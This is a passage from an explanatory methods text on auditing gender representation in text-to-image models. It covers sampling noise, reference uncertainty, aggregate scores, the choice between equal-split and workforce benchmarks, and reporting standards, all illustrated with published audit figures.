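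The 12-point standard deviation used above reflects both chance and real differences between wordings. Even if wording had no effect, five batches of 20 images would give different shares. For a true share of 50%, the standard deviation from sampling alone is √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 20), or 11.2 points. It falls to 8.9 points for a share of 20% or 80%, and to zero when every image shows the same gender.

Gupta and Brown's averages of 9.6 to 13.3 points therefore include a good deal of noise. Lum and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the average sampling variance from the observed variance. For an occupation near 50%, sampling alone gives a standard deviation of about 11.2 points. If the observed standard deviation is 13.3 points, the corrected variance is 13.3² − 11.2², or about 51, which gives a corrected standard deviation of about 7 points. If it is 9.6 points, no variance remains after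 the correction, since chance alone typically produces more.

Noise may also partly explain why Gupta and Brown found greater sensitivity for historically female occupations than for male ones. Images of the male occupations showed men about 95% of the time, and at that share sampling noise is only about 5 points. Most shares for the female occupations were closer to 50%, where noise is larger. Noise is a less convincing explanation for the rise in sensitivity from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, because both models' shares were about 29 points from 50% on average. Separating noise from real differences would require the share for each prompt.

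Resampling the images to get an interval for the corrected figure adds more noise. Lum and colleagues simulated groups of equal size with real differences between them. Their 95% intervals contained the true variance 15% of the time with no correction, 68% with one correction and 95% with a second correction for the resampling.

### Uncertainty in the reference

The uniform reference is exact by definition, but workforce and training-data references are usually estimates. If the generated images and the reference come from separate samples, their errors combine in the same way as those of two unpaired models in Miller's framework:

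SE of gap = √(SE of generated share² + SE of reference share²)

In the Census Bureau estimate described earlier, women made up 15.5% of farming, fishing and forestry workers, plus or minus 9.0 points. The bureau normally publishes 90% margins, so the standard error is 9.0 ÷ 1.645, or 5.5 points. If 10 of 100 generated images show women, the generated share has a standard error of 3.0 points, and the gap between the two shares has a standard error of 6.2 points. The gap is −5.5 points, with a 95% interval from about −18 to +7. Treating the reference as exact would give a misleadingly narrow interval, from about −11 to 0.

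When the reference is training data, the auditor can reduce its sampling error by labelling more images. Seshadri and colleagues found 20.6% women in their training images of engineers and 2.6% in the generated ones. If all 500 images in each set were usable, the standard errors would be 1.8 and 0.7 percentage points, and the gap would be −18.0 points, plus or minus 3.8.

These formulas don't account for uncertainty about which occupation the prompt describes. For an ambiguous word such as "cleaner", an auditor should calculate a separate interval for each possible occupation.

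## Combining occupations into one score for a model

An audit of 75 occupations produces 75 gaps, but people comparing models will want a single score for each model. Auditors use several such scores, and each omits some information.

| Score | How to compute it | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled share | Women's share of all usable images, whatever the occupation | Too many women in some occupations and too few in others |
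| Mean signed gap | Average of the signed gaps | The same |
| Mean absolute gap | Average of the gaps without their signs | Which gender the model shows too often |
| Worst case | Largest absolute gap | Every other occupation |
| Count within a tolerance | Number of occupations with a gap below, say, 5 points | How far off the rest are |
| Correlation | How closely the generated shares rise and fall with the workforce shares | The size of the gaps |

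### Gaps that cancel

If every occupation has the same number of images, the mean signed gap equals the pooled share of women minus the average reference share. Gupta and Brown chose ten historically male occupations and ten historically female ones, and women's workforce shares across the 20 average just over 50%. Stable Diffusion 1.5 showed women in 23% of its images, so its mean signed gap is about −27 points whether the reference is an equal split or workforce statistics. For nurses alone, the two references give results 37 points apart, but the difference almost disappears in the average because the list balances male and female occupations.

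Averaging absolute gaps instead of signed ones can change whether a newer model appears less skewed. Between Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, the pooled share of men fell from 77.0% to 70.1%, closer to an equal split. But the mean absolute gap from an equal split barely changed, from 28.9 to 29.1 points, so the average occupation came no closer. The newer model showed more women in the historically female occupations (about 55%, up from 40%) but slightly fewer in the historically male ones (about 5%, down from 6%).

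Zhao, Andrews and Xiang (2022), in *Men Also Do Laundry*, found the same problem in programs that label photographs. On a dataset of everyday actions, one measure of how much the programs amplified gender associations was 0.7 when positive and negative changes could cancel out, and 11.9 when their signs were ignored. Zhao and colleagues suggest reporting both versions.

### Two models with similar pooled shares

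Two of the 13 models that Contreras tested in 2025 show how much a pooled share can hide. An automated tool wrote one prompt for each of 75 professions, of which 25 were male-typed, 25 were female-typed and 25 had no strong stereotype. Each model received every prompt once. The models refused ten requests, leaving 965 images. The tool judged whether each image showed a man, and a human rater agreed with it on 135 of 140 images.

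Contreras is co-founder and chief executive of Aymara, which sells the tool (Contreras, *Sesgo en la IA*, slides, 2024). The paper recommends independent audits with benchmarks like this one, so the company has an interest in the conclusion. Readers can at least recompute the scores from the published shares.

The table does this for six of the models. The percentages are men's shares because that is what Contreras reports. Each of the two gap columns shows the average absolute gap across the three categories, in percentage points.

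| Model | All images | Male-typed | No stereotype | Female-typed | Gap from equal split | Gap from US workforce | Relative amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gen-4 (Runway) | 46.7% | 96.0% | 40.0% | 4.0% | 34 | 13 | +43.8% |
| Nova Canvas (Amazon) | 48.6% | 64.0% | 44.0% | 37.5% | 11 | 14 | −58.5% |
| Titan G1 v2 (Amazon) | 48.5% | 75.0% | 60.0% | 20.0% | 22 | 6 | −14.3% |
| Imagen 4 (Google) | 52.0% | 96.0% | 44.0% | 16.0% | 29 | 7 | +25.6% |
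| Imagen 4 Fast (Google) | 57.3% | 88.0% | 60.0% | 24.0% | 25 | 8 | +0.6% |
| Recraft V3 (Recraft) | 73.3% | 100.0% | 96.0% | 24.0% | 41 | 24 | +19.9% |
| *US workforce* | *49.3%* | *81.1%* | *49.8%* | *17.0%* | | | |

Gen-4 and Nova Canvas are both balanced by the pooled share, which doesn't differ significantly from 50% for either model. But Gen-4 showed a man in 24 of 25 male-typed professions and in only one of 25 female-typed ones. Its share of men across those 50 images is exactly 50%, even though it separates men and women almost completely by type of profession.

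Nova Canvas is clearly better when the benchmark is an equal split, because it is closer to 50% in all three categories. Gen-4 is closer to the workforce figures in both stereotyped categories. It is off by 14.9 points for male-typed professions and 13.0 for female-typed ones, compared with 17.1 and 20.5 for Nova Canvas. Gen-4 exaggerates the real imbalance, while Nova Canvas understates it. With the third category included, the models' average errors against the workforce are 13 and 14 points, which is close to a tie because a single image moves a category by about 4 points.

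Contreras's main ranking uses a "Fairness Score", which is 1 minus twice the mean absolute gap from an equal split, with the gap written as a fraction. Nova Canvas ranks first with 0.78. Gen-4 scores 0.32, the same as two FLUX models that showed men in 69.3% of all images. If the workforce averages replace 50% in the calculation, Nova Canvas drops to sixth and Titan ranks first.

Titan refused nine prompts, all for male-typed professions, so those professions count for less in its pooled share of men. Giving the three categories equal weight raises that share from 48.5% to 51.7%, which moves it from below an equal split to above it.

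The ranking is already history. AWS's *Nova Canvas*, a technical page from Amazon's cloud division, gives September 30, 2026 as that model's end-of-life date.

### Ranking by relative amplification

Contreras also ranks the models by relative amplification, averaging each model's scores for male-typed and female-typed professions. Gen-4 has the highest average and Nova Canvas the lowest.

Zero means a match with the workforce on this scale, so Nova Canvas is further from a match than Gen-4. Treating the lowest score as the best favors models that understate the real skew or even reverse it. An equal split scores −100%, while a model that showed men in 20% of male-typed professions and 80% of female-typed ones would score about −194% and rank first, despite nearly swapping the two workforces.

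An auditor who wants images to be less skewed than the workforce can reasonably aim for a low score. But that auditor's target is an equal split, so the mean absolute gap from 50% would measure progress more directly.

Averaging the two categories also lets errors cancel. Imagen 4 Fast exaggerated the imbalance in male-typed professions by 22% and reduced it in female-typed ones by 21%, so its score of +0.6% makes it appear to match the workforce almost perfectly. The score leaves out the third category, professions without a stereotype. Recraft V3 showed men in 96% of these, but its score is still less than half of Gen-4's.

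### Errors within a category

Even the category shares are averages over 25 professions. For male-typed professions, the average gap from the American workforce is 12 points, but individual gaps range from 9 points too few men to 48.5 points too many. The largest gap must belong to the profession with the most even workforce in that group, 51.5% men, so every image of that profession showed a man. One female-typed profession had about 60 points too many men, and another had 24 points too few.

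The design can't show which of the 13 models made these errors. With one image per profession, a model's share of men in any profession is either 0% or 100%. Its absolute gap from an equal split is always 50 points, even if the model is perfectly balanced, so its average gap over all 75 professions is also 50 points. This is the extreme case of the small-sample bias that Lum and colleagues describe. Contreras avoids this bias by calculating shares for whole categories, but this lets errors within a category cancel out.

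### Worst cases and tolerances

Reporting a model's worst result highlights a failure that an average would dilute. For example, *Amazon Titan Image Generator*, AWS's public description of the model of that name, reports that 52% of the faces were female on prompts about retail products. In a separate test of 14 occupations, the "gender disparity" was below 5% for nine, but the worst result was for housekeepers, with 99% women.

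A worst-case score also tends to be too high, because the largest of many gaps is often one that chance has enlarged. Lum and colleagues found this upward bias in scores based on extremes as well as in averages. If a perfectly balanced model generated 20 images for each of 20 occupations, its worst gap from an equal split would average about 24 percentage points. With 100 images per occupation, it would average about 11. Worst-case scores can therefore be compared fairly only between audits with similar numbers of occupations and images.

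Counting the occupations that fall within a tolerance has a similar weakness, because a strict tolerance needs many images. AWS's *Amazon Nova Canvas* (2025) reports a disparity below 5% for all 14 occupations, which seems to conflict with the 64% and 37.5% men that Contreras found. Both could be right, because the occupations and prompts differed and Contreras had only about 25 images per category. AWS names five of its 14 occupations and gives neither the number of images nor a definition of disparity, so readers can't tell how strong its result is.

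### Correlation with the workforce

Researchers often report the correlation between the generated shares and the workforce shares. The usual coefficient, *r*, is 1 when the points for all occupations lie on a rising straight line, even if the two shares differ. The table shows four invented models tested on five occupations, each labelled by women's share of its workforce.

| Model | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | *r* | Mean absolute gap |
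|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves every share | 5% | 15% | 25% | 35% | 45% | 1.00 | 25 points |
| Exaggerates every imbalance | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | 1.00 | 6 points |
| Makes scattered errors | 20% | 22% | 58% | 62% | 88% | 0.96 | 7 points |
| Always shows an equal split | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | Undefined | 24 points |

The first model never shows a majority of women in any occupation, yet its correlation is perfect. The third model's shares are much closer to those in the workforce, but its correlation is lower. The last model's correlation is undefined because its shares don't vary across occupations.

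Naik and Nushi found this pattern in generated images. They generated 50 images of people for each occupation with two early models and had three crowd workers label each image. Women's shares of the images correlated with their shares in American labour statistics for 2022, at 0.84 for DALL-E 2 and 0.87 for the first version of Stable Diffusion. But the women's share was within 5 percentage points of the labour data in only eight of the 43 occupations for DALL-E 2 and seven for Stable Diffusion.

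Chance explains some of those misses. With 50 images per occupation, a model that matched the workforce exactly would land within 5 points about 52% of the time for an evenly split occupation and about 77% of the time for one with 10% women. On average, it would still pass for at least half of the occupations, far more than seven or eight.

Contreras found a correlation of 0.87 with the American workforce and suggests that the models closely mirror society, but also concludes that they amplify its imbalances. Both can be true, as the second invented model shows.

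That correlation also depends heavily on which professions were chosen. The three categories have very different workforce shares, so a model can achieve a high correlation just by distinguishing between them. If every profession in a category had received that category's average share of men, the correlation would have been about 0.89, slightly higher than the actual one. Within the categories, it was only 0.45 for female-typed professions, 0.39 for male-typed ones and 0.55 for the rest.

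Rank correlation, which compares only the order of the occupations, discards even more. *MineTheGap* (2025) uses it to check a score meant to find biased prompts. Its workforce ranking orders occupations by the size of the majority, whichever gender that is, so hairdressers (92.4% women) come between groundskeepers (93.8% men) and carpet installers (92.3% men). This is a reasonable way to check whether a score detects strong skews, but it can't show that the images match the workforce, because hairdressers could receive the same rank whether a model drew them all as men or all as women.

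### Which occupations count, and how much

Every combined score depends on the list of occupations. Gen-4's share of men, for example, is 50% if male-typed and female-typed professions count equally, but 73% if three quarters of the list is male-typed. Gupta and Brown write in their summary that models underrepresent women by 20 to 46 points on average, but the upper figure comes from the ten historically female occupations alone. Across all 20 occupations, the averages range from 20 to 31 points.

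Auditors can also introduce bias by choosing occupations after seeing some results. Gupta and Brown tested GPT-image-1 on only the five occupations most stereotyped in the Stable Diffusion images, and it showed about 16 points fewer men. Part of that difference may come from the selection, which favours occupations where the older models did unusually badly. Naik and Nushi dropped prompts such as "a garbage collector" because the images mostly showed containers, so their final list also depended on what the models produced.

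Weights matter as much as the list. A combined signed gap has the general form:

combined gap = *w*₁ × gap₁ + *w*₂ × gap₂ + … , where the weights add up to 1

Most audits give every occupation the same weight, but larger occupations count for more in official workforce totals. In 2025 the United States had about 3.5 million registered nurses, 87.3% of them women, and 121,000 bricklayers and stonemasons, for whom the published share of women was 0.0%. If a model matched both shares and generated the same number of images for each occupation, 44% of its images would show women. Women make up 84% of the two workforces combined, so the model would appear to underrepresent women by 40 percentage points even though it matched the share in each occupation.

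In *Bias in Generative AI*, Zhou, Abhishek and colleagues (2024) generated portraits for 1,016 job titles from O*NET, an American database of occupations, and gave every title equal weight. Women made up 23% of the people in Midjourney's portraits, 35% in those from a version of Stable Diffusion and 42% in DALL-E 2's. They compared these figures with women's 46.8% share of all American employment, in which larger occupations count for more, and concluded that all three models amplified the real disparity. The right comparison is women's average workforce share across the same titles, weighted equally. That average could be several points above or below 46.8%, enough to change the conclusion about DALL-E 2, though probably not about Midjourney.

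The result for DALL-E 2 also depends on which occupations in their list are included. Compared with an equal split, its images skewed towards men across the whole list, but towards women in the occupations that require the most preparation, where women hold 59% of the real jobs.

*Stable Bias* (Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues, 2023) audited 146 occupations and found only 20% to 22% women for DALL-E 2, about half of Zhou and colleagues' figure. The different list of occupations is one possible reason. Other possible reasons are that Luccioni and colleagues used a different prompt and counted gendered words in machine-written descriptions of the images, while Zhou and colleagues used a face classifier.

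The choice of weights should depend on what the score is meant to measure. Equal weights give the result for the average occupation, while weighting by employment reflects the occupation of the average worker. To measure what users see, an auditor would weight each occupation by how often people request it, which usually only the developer knows. Zhao and colleagues recommend adjusting the weights to the setting where people will use the system. For a company that illustrates hospital websites, for example, nurses and surgeons should count for far more than bricklayers. If the auditor publishes the numbers of women and men for every occupation, readers interested in other uses can apply their own weights.

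## Scoring the same images against different references, and reporting the result

Anyone with the counts from an audit can score the images against several references. Changing the reference affects only the size of the gap for many occupations, but it reverses the direction for others, and a simple rule shows which ones.

### When the direction changes

Let *G* be the percentage of people in the generated images who are women, and *R* the percentage of the workforce who are women. The signed gap is *G* − 50 against an equal split and *G* − *R* against the workforce. The two gaps have opposite signs exactly when *G* lies between 50 and *R*, and in that case the direction of the skew depends on the reference. The same rule applies if *R* is women's share in the training data or any other reference.

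| Generated share | Do the two gaps have the same direction? | Larger absolute gap | Effect on the real majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further from 50% than the workforce, on the same side | Yes | From the equal split | Exaggerated |
| Between 50% and the workforce | No | From whichever reference is further away | Understated |
| On the other side of 50% | Yes | From the workforce | Reversed |

An equal split and workforce statistics give opposite directions of skew when the share of women in the images falls between the workforce share and 50%. In the list of 20 occupations that Gupta and Brown used, the gap between those two figures ranges from 2 points for scientists (48% women) to 46 points for construction workers and mechanics (4% women). The choice of reference can therefore easily change the direction of the skew for mechanics, but hardly ever for scientists.

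For a prompt such as "a person", an equal split and the world population are almost the same reference, because women make up about half of the world's population. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* found 29.4% women in images from GPT Image 1.5 and 93.7% in images from Gemini Flash 2.5 Image, both models from 2025. The first model shows too few women and the second too many by either reference. The prompt's wording could still reverse the result. GPT Image 1.5 showed women in 0.8% of images for "a human being" and 72.5% for "someone".

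### Two scores for four Stable Diffusion models

Gupta and Brown give each of their four older models two overall scores: the mean absolute gap from 50% and the mean signed gap from American workforce figures. The table adds the mean signed gap from 50%, calculated from the pooled shares, and two imaginary models for comparison.

| Model | Women in all images | Mean absolute gap from 50% | Mean signed gap from 50% | Mean signed gap from the workforce |
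|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 23.0% | 28.9 | −27.0 | −27.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 22.7% | 31.5 | −27.3 | −27.6 |
| SDXL | 19.0% | 32.5 | −31.0 | −31.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 29.9% | 29.1 | −20.1 | −20.4 |
| *Matches every workforce share* | 50.35% | 30.95 | +0.35 | 0 |
| *Always shows an equal split* | 50% | 0 | 0 | −0.35 |

A model that matched the workforce in all 20 occupations would have a mean absolute gap of 30.95 points from an equal split. It would score worse than Stable Diffusion 1.5, which produced no female programmers. A model that always showed an equal split would have a signed workforce gap of almost zero, even though it would differ from the workforce by an average of 30.95 points per occupation. Neither published score therefore shows whether a model depicts the workforce accurately.

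The two scores also rank the models differently. Stable Diffusion 1.5 ranks first by absolute gap from 50%, and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium ranks first by signed gap from the workforce. With this balanced list of occupations, the mean signed gap is nearly the same against either reference, and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium ranks first on both. Switching from absolute to signed averaging therefore changes the ranking even with the reference kept at 50%.

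Gupta and Brown do not report the remaining combination, the mean absolute gap from the workforce, but their other figures limit what it could be. Gupta and Brown say that nearly all the workforce gaps are negative, except for mechanics and pilots in some models, so dropping the signs changes the averages little. The mean absolute gap must be at least 27.1 points for Stable Diffusion 1.5. For Stable Diffusion 3 Medium it is between 20.4 and 25.0, because the model showed so few women in male occupations that mechanics could add at most 4.6 points. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium would therefore lead on this measure too.

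Changing only the reference would also have changed the ranking. Stable Diffusion 1.5 ranks first in only one of the four combinations, and its 0.2-point lead there is well within sampling error.

### More reversals in the less skewed model

Stable Diffusion 3 Medium showed mostly women in seven of the ten historically female occupations, compared with two to four for the earlier models. In all seven, women's share of the images was below their share of the workforce, so the model showed too many women compared with an equal split but too few compared with workforce statistics. The earlier models usually showed mostly men, which is too few women by both references, so they had fewer such conflicts. As developers reduce a strong skew towards men, the choice of reference can start to matter in more occupations.

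The choice of reference can also affect claims about progress, as with images of pilots. The three earlier models showed women in 12% to 20% of these images, and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium showed them in 2%. Gupta and Brown call this a notable regression. It is a regression against an equal split, where the gap grew from 30–38 percentage points to 48. But women make up 9% of the pilot workforce, so the earlier models were 3 to 11 points above that reference and the newer one is 7 points below it, which makes it about as close as the earlier models were.

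Gupta and Brown's five largest deviations from the workforce, at 57 to 62 points, are for social workers, hair stylists and teachers, who are 74% to 92% women in their workforce data. In summarizing their results, they incorrectly write that the largest deviations occur in nearly balanced occupations, such as scientist, where the gaps are 30 to 47 points.

Other audits also cast doubt on some of the generated shares. DeepFace labelled 60% of SDXL's nurses as women in this audit, while AlDahoul and colleagues found 99.3% in 10,000 images from the same model. For Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, this audit found 58%. Girrbach and colleagues found an average of about 96% women in nursing jobs across five models, including Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Even if the other four showed only women, its share must have been at least 80%.

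The classifier, the prompts and the low 512 × 512 resolution could each explain part of the difference. With AlDahoul and colleagues' figure, SDXL would be 12 points above the nursing workforce instead of 27 below it. An auditor should rule out an error of that size before debating the reference.

### Reversals in single occupations

In Gupta and Brown's small test of GPT-image-1, six of 20 firefighters were women. That 30% share is 20 percentage points below an equal split and 22 points above the workforce share of 8%. An auditor could use the same 20 images to argue that the model underrepresents women or that it overrepresents them, depending on the reference. The evidence for overrepresentation is stronger, because the 95% interval for the share runs from about 15% to 52%, which includes 50% but not 8%.

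The same model showed women in seven of 20 cleaner images, or 35%. This is 15 points below an equal split, 11 below the blended workforce figure of 46% and 6 above the figure for janitors alone. Even an auditor who uses workforce statistics could therefore find women either underrepresented or overrepresented, depending on which kind of cleaner the auditor has in mind.

A correction can also move results closer to one reference and further from another. Raza, Powers and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Away Stereotypes?*, asked five models for pictures of five occupations, first with a neutral prompt and then with added instructions to show diverse people. With the instructions, women's share of the chief executives generated by FLUX.1-dev fell from 56% to 33%. The gap from an equal split grew from +6 to −17 points. In Gupta and Brown's workforce data, 31% of chief executives are women, so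 the gap from the workforce shrank from +25 to +2 points.

With about ten images per prompt, chance could explain the fall. Raza and colleagues describe some models as overcorrecting but state no reference distribution, so readers often can't judge the claim. The missing reference hardly matters for Imagen 4, whose share of women among chief executives rose from 50% to 90%, which is far too high by either reference.

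### Majorities in 365 occupations

Girrbach and colleagues made a much larger comparison with the workforce, using five models from 2024 and the 365 occupations for which official figures give the share of women. They sorted the occupations by whether men or women hold most of the jobs. They called the bias amplified if the majority gender had a larger share in the images than in the workforce, and reduced if it had a smaller share.

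They report the results as percentages of all 365 occupations, which makes them easy to misread. Flux amplified the male majority in 44.11% of occupations, or 161 of the 365, but only 187 occupations have a male majority. The table converts the published percentages into counts.

| Model | Male majorities amplified (of 187) | Female majorities amplified (of 178) | Fewer women than in the workforce (of 365) |
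|---|---|---|---|
| Flux | 161 (86%) | 108 (61%) | 231 (63%) |
| Flux-Schnell | 165 (88%) | 113 (63%) | 230 (63%) |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 159 (85%) | 94 (53%) | 243 (67%) |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 148 (79%) | 75 (42%) | 251 (69%) |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 153 (82%) | 73 (41%) | 258 (71%) |

All five models amplified most male majorities. The results for female majorities are mixed. The paper's text says the Stable Diffusion models reduced female majorities more often than they amplified them, but its figures for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large show the opposite, with 94 amplified and 84 reduced.

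The last column combines amplified male majorities with reduced female ones, since both mean fewer women than in the workforce. Ranking the models by this column almost reverses their order by amplification. Flux-Schnell amplified the most majorities (278 of 365) but underrepresented women in the fewest occupations. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium amplified only 226 but underrepresented women in the most occupations. Amplifying stereotypes and underrepresenting women are therefore separate findings, even with the same images and the same reference.

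The "reduced" category includes occupations where the majority switched, so a "reduced" result is not always closer to the workforce. About 40% of American dentists are women, but three of the five models showed women in at least 70% of their dentist images. These results count as a reduced male majority, although they are at least 30 points from the workforce figure. The method also counts every difference, however small, so a model that matched the workforce perfectly would still appear to amplify roughly half of the majorities by chance.

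The counts also limit how often the choice of reference can change the direction of the skew. When a model amplifies a majority, that gender's share of the images is further from 50% than its share of the workforce, so both references give the same direction. The references can disagree only when a model reduces the majority, which happened in 87 to 142 of the 365 occupations, depending on the model. The direction therefore depends on the reference in at most 24% to 39% of occupations.

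Using a different country's statistics can also change the conclusion. *BAFIS*, published in June 2026, compared five models from 2023 and 2024 with figures from Germany's Federal Employment Agency. It found no general increase in bias, whereas earlier work using American figures had found one. In technical and engineering jobs, four of the five models were less skewed towards men than the German workforce statistics.

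The difference may not be due to the country, because the models, prompts and occupations also differed, and the German figures cover broad sectors that only loosely match the 151 tested occupations. One set of German prompts used feminine job titles, such as *Buchhalterin* for an accountant, which would raise the share of women in any average that includes that set.

### Models released in 2026

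Some recent audits cover the newest models but don't measure gender shares. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 image generators, including GPT Image 2, Nano Banana 2 and Midjourney v8. Its main prompts named the person's sex, so the results can't show which gender the models produce by default. The study measured attractiveness, where the direction of the skew can also depend on the reference. On both main automated measures, the generated faces scored higher on average than photographs of ordinary people but lower than photographs of professional fashion models.

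Entezami, Lan and Endres (2026), in *Generative AI May Reinforce Social Biases in Software Engineering Education*, report gender counts for GPT Image 2 (released in 2026) and Imagen 4 (released in 2025). They wrote 25 prompts based on university course materials, such as "a software engineer debugging a project", and generated ten images per prompt with each model. Two annotators labelled the people in the images. The paper also cites a survey in which women made up 24% of American bachelor's students in computer science. The table compares the images with that figure and with an equal split. It leaves out people whose gender was unclear.

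| Images | Women | Share of women | Gap from an equal split (points) | Gap from the student share (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2, one person | 9 of 134 | 6.7% | −43.3 | −17.3 |
| GPT Image 2, groups | 212 of 452 | 46.9% | −3.1 | +22.9 |
| Imagen 4, one person | 18 of 105 | 17.1% | −32.9 | −6.9 |
| Imagen 4, groups | 156 of 663 | 23.5% | −26.5 | −0.5 |

When GPT Image 2 draws one person, the share of women is below both an equal split and the share among students. In its groups, the share of women is close to half, which is almost twice the share among students. Pooling the two types of image would give 37.7% women, which describes neither type. In Imagen 4's groups, the share of women almost exactly matches the share among students, but the annotators could not assign a gender to 125 people. Depending on the gender of those people, the true share could be anywhere from 20%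 to 36%.

Averages over prompts hide further differences. All nine women in GPT Image 2's single-person images came from prompts about user interfaces, and ten of the 18 in Imagen 4's came from prompts about using AI. Entezami and colleagues tested men against everyone else, which implies an equal split, and did not test against the 24%. The student share fits pictures of a class, but for a picture of a working software engineer, an auditor should use the share of women among software developers.

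### What the report should state

Readers need enough information to repeat the comparison and to try another reference. A report should give:

- **The model:** its exact version, the dates and settings used, and whether the system rewrote the prompts.
- **The images:** the full prompts, the number of images for each, and separate results for single people and groups.
- **The losses:** the number of refused requests and discarded images, with reasons.
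- **The labels:** who or what assigned them, and how accurate they were for women and for men on images from the same audit.
- **The reference:** its source, country, year and exact category, why the auditor chose it, and whether that was before or after seeing the images.
- **The counts:** the numbers of women and men for every occupation, along with both shares and the signed gap.
- **The uncertainty:** an interval for each share, and the value against which each test compared it.
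- **The overall score:** whether it averages signed or absolute gaps, and how it weights the occupations.

Researchers also have to state which share they subtract from which. Gupta and Brown subtract the workforce share from the generated share, and Girrbach and colleagues do the reverse. A gap of −20 points therefore means the images show too few women by the first paper's method and too many by the second's.

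Publishing both shares also lets readers catch mistakes. Gupta and Brown report a gap of −62 points for social workers in Stable Diffusion 2.1, but the shares printed beside it, 82% and 22%, differ by 60. None of the five parts of Luna and colleagues' THUMB card is specifically for the reference, so an auditor who uses the card should record the reference with the audit strategy.

Here is a sample results paragraph for one occupation, with figures from Gupta and Brown's audit:

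The auditors used Stable Diffusion 3 Medium to generate 100 images of nurses, 20 from each of five gender-neutral prompts. DeepFace labelled 58 as women and 42 as men (95% interval for the share of women: 48% to 67%). The share of women is 8 points above an equal split, a difference that chance could explain. It is 29 points below women's 87% share of registered nurses in the United States in 2023, as reported by the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and that figure is well outside the interval. The interval applies only to these five prompts and does not account for labelling errors. One reviewer checked 50 images from the whole audit and agreed with 48 of the labels, but the sample was too small to estimate accuracy for nurses. Other audits have found much higher shares of women among generated nurses.

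The paragraph gives both comparisons equal space and draws a separate conclusion from each. If the auditor declared one reference as the target in advance, the report should present that comparison first and label the other as additional.

### What "biased", "reflects society" and "amplifies" can claim

A claim that a model is "biased" is incomplete without a reference. A test against an equal split can support the claim that a model favours men when the prompt names no gender, but it can't show that the model misrepresents an occupation. *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI*, for example, found men in 73.9% of 134 Midjourney images, far more than an equal split would produce. That supports a claim about the model's default across those prompts, but with only one image per occupation and prompt style, it can't show how skewed any single occupation is.

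A gap of zero doesn't show that the images are unbiased, because they may still portray women and men differently. Correcting those differences can make gender harder to count. Chakraborty and colleagues developed a method that makes images of men and women at work more alike. After the correction, a second AI model described 21% of the women as visually ambiguous, up from 13%. If an auditor left ambiguous people out of the count, this could lower the measured share of women.

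An auditor can say that a model "reflects society" only if its images match a named population in each occupation, within a margin the auditor set in advance. A high correlation, a pooled share near the workforce average, or a test that finds no significant difference is not enough. GPT-image-1 showed women in four of 20 programmer images, 2 points below the 22% US workforce share, but the 95% interval runs from 8% to 42%, so the result is compatible with a large gap in either direction. It would be accurate to call this result "close to the US workforce share in this small sample."

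"Amplifies" applies only when the generated share is on the same side of 50% as the reference but further from it. Engineers in Gupta and Brown's audit fit this definition because women are 16% of the workforce and 3% to 4% of the images. Social workers do not fit it, even though the paper lists them among its largest "amplification gaps". Women hold 82% of those jobs but appear in only 20% to 29% of the images from the three earlier models, so the images reverse the majority.

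The table lists the evidence that each claim needs, with separate rows for amplifying the workforce and amplifying the training data.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Example of a supported statement |
|---|---|---|
| Favours one gender | A clear gap from an equal split | "Stable Diffusion 1.5 showed no women in 100 programmer images, 50 points below an equal split." |
| Underrepresents women relative to the workforce | A clear negative gap from a named country's figures | "Stable Diffusion 3 Medium showed women in 58% of nurse images, compared with 87% of US registered nurses in 2023." |
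| Reflects the workforce | Every tested occupation within a margin set in advance, with enough images to show it | None of the audits in this section supports this claim. |
| Amplifies a workforce imbalance | A generated share on the same side of 50% as the workforce share, but clearly further away | "Women are 16% of US engineers but 3% to 4% of the engineers in the images." |
| Amplifies its training data | The same comparison, with training images whose captions match the prompt | "The model showed a larger male majority than the matching training images did." |
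| Reverses the real majority | A generated share clearly on the other side of 50% from the workforce share | "Women are 74% of US elementary teachers in the reference but 17% of the teachers in Stable Diffusion 2.1's images." |
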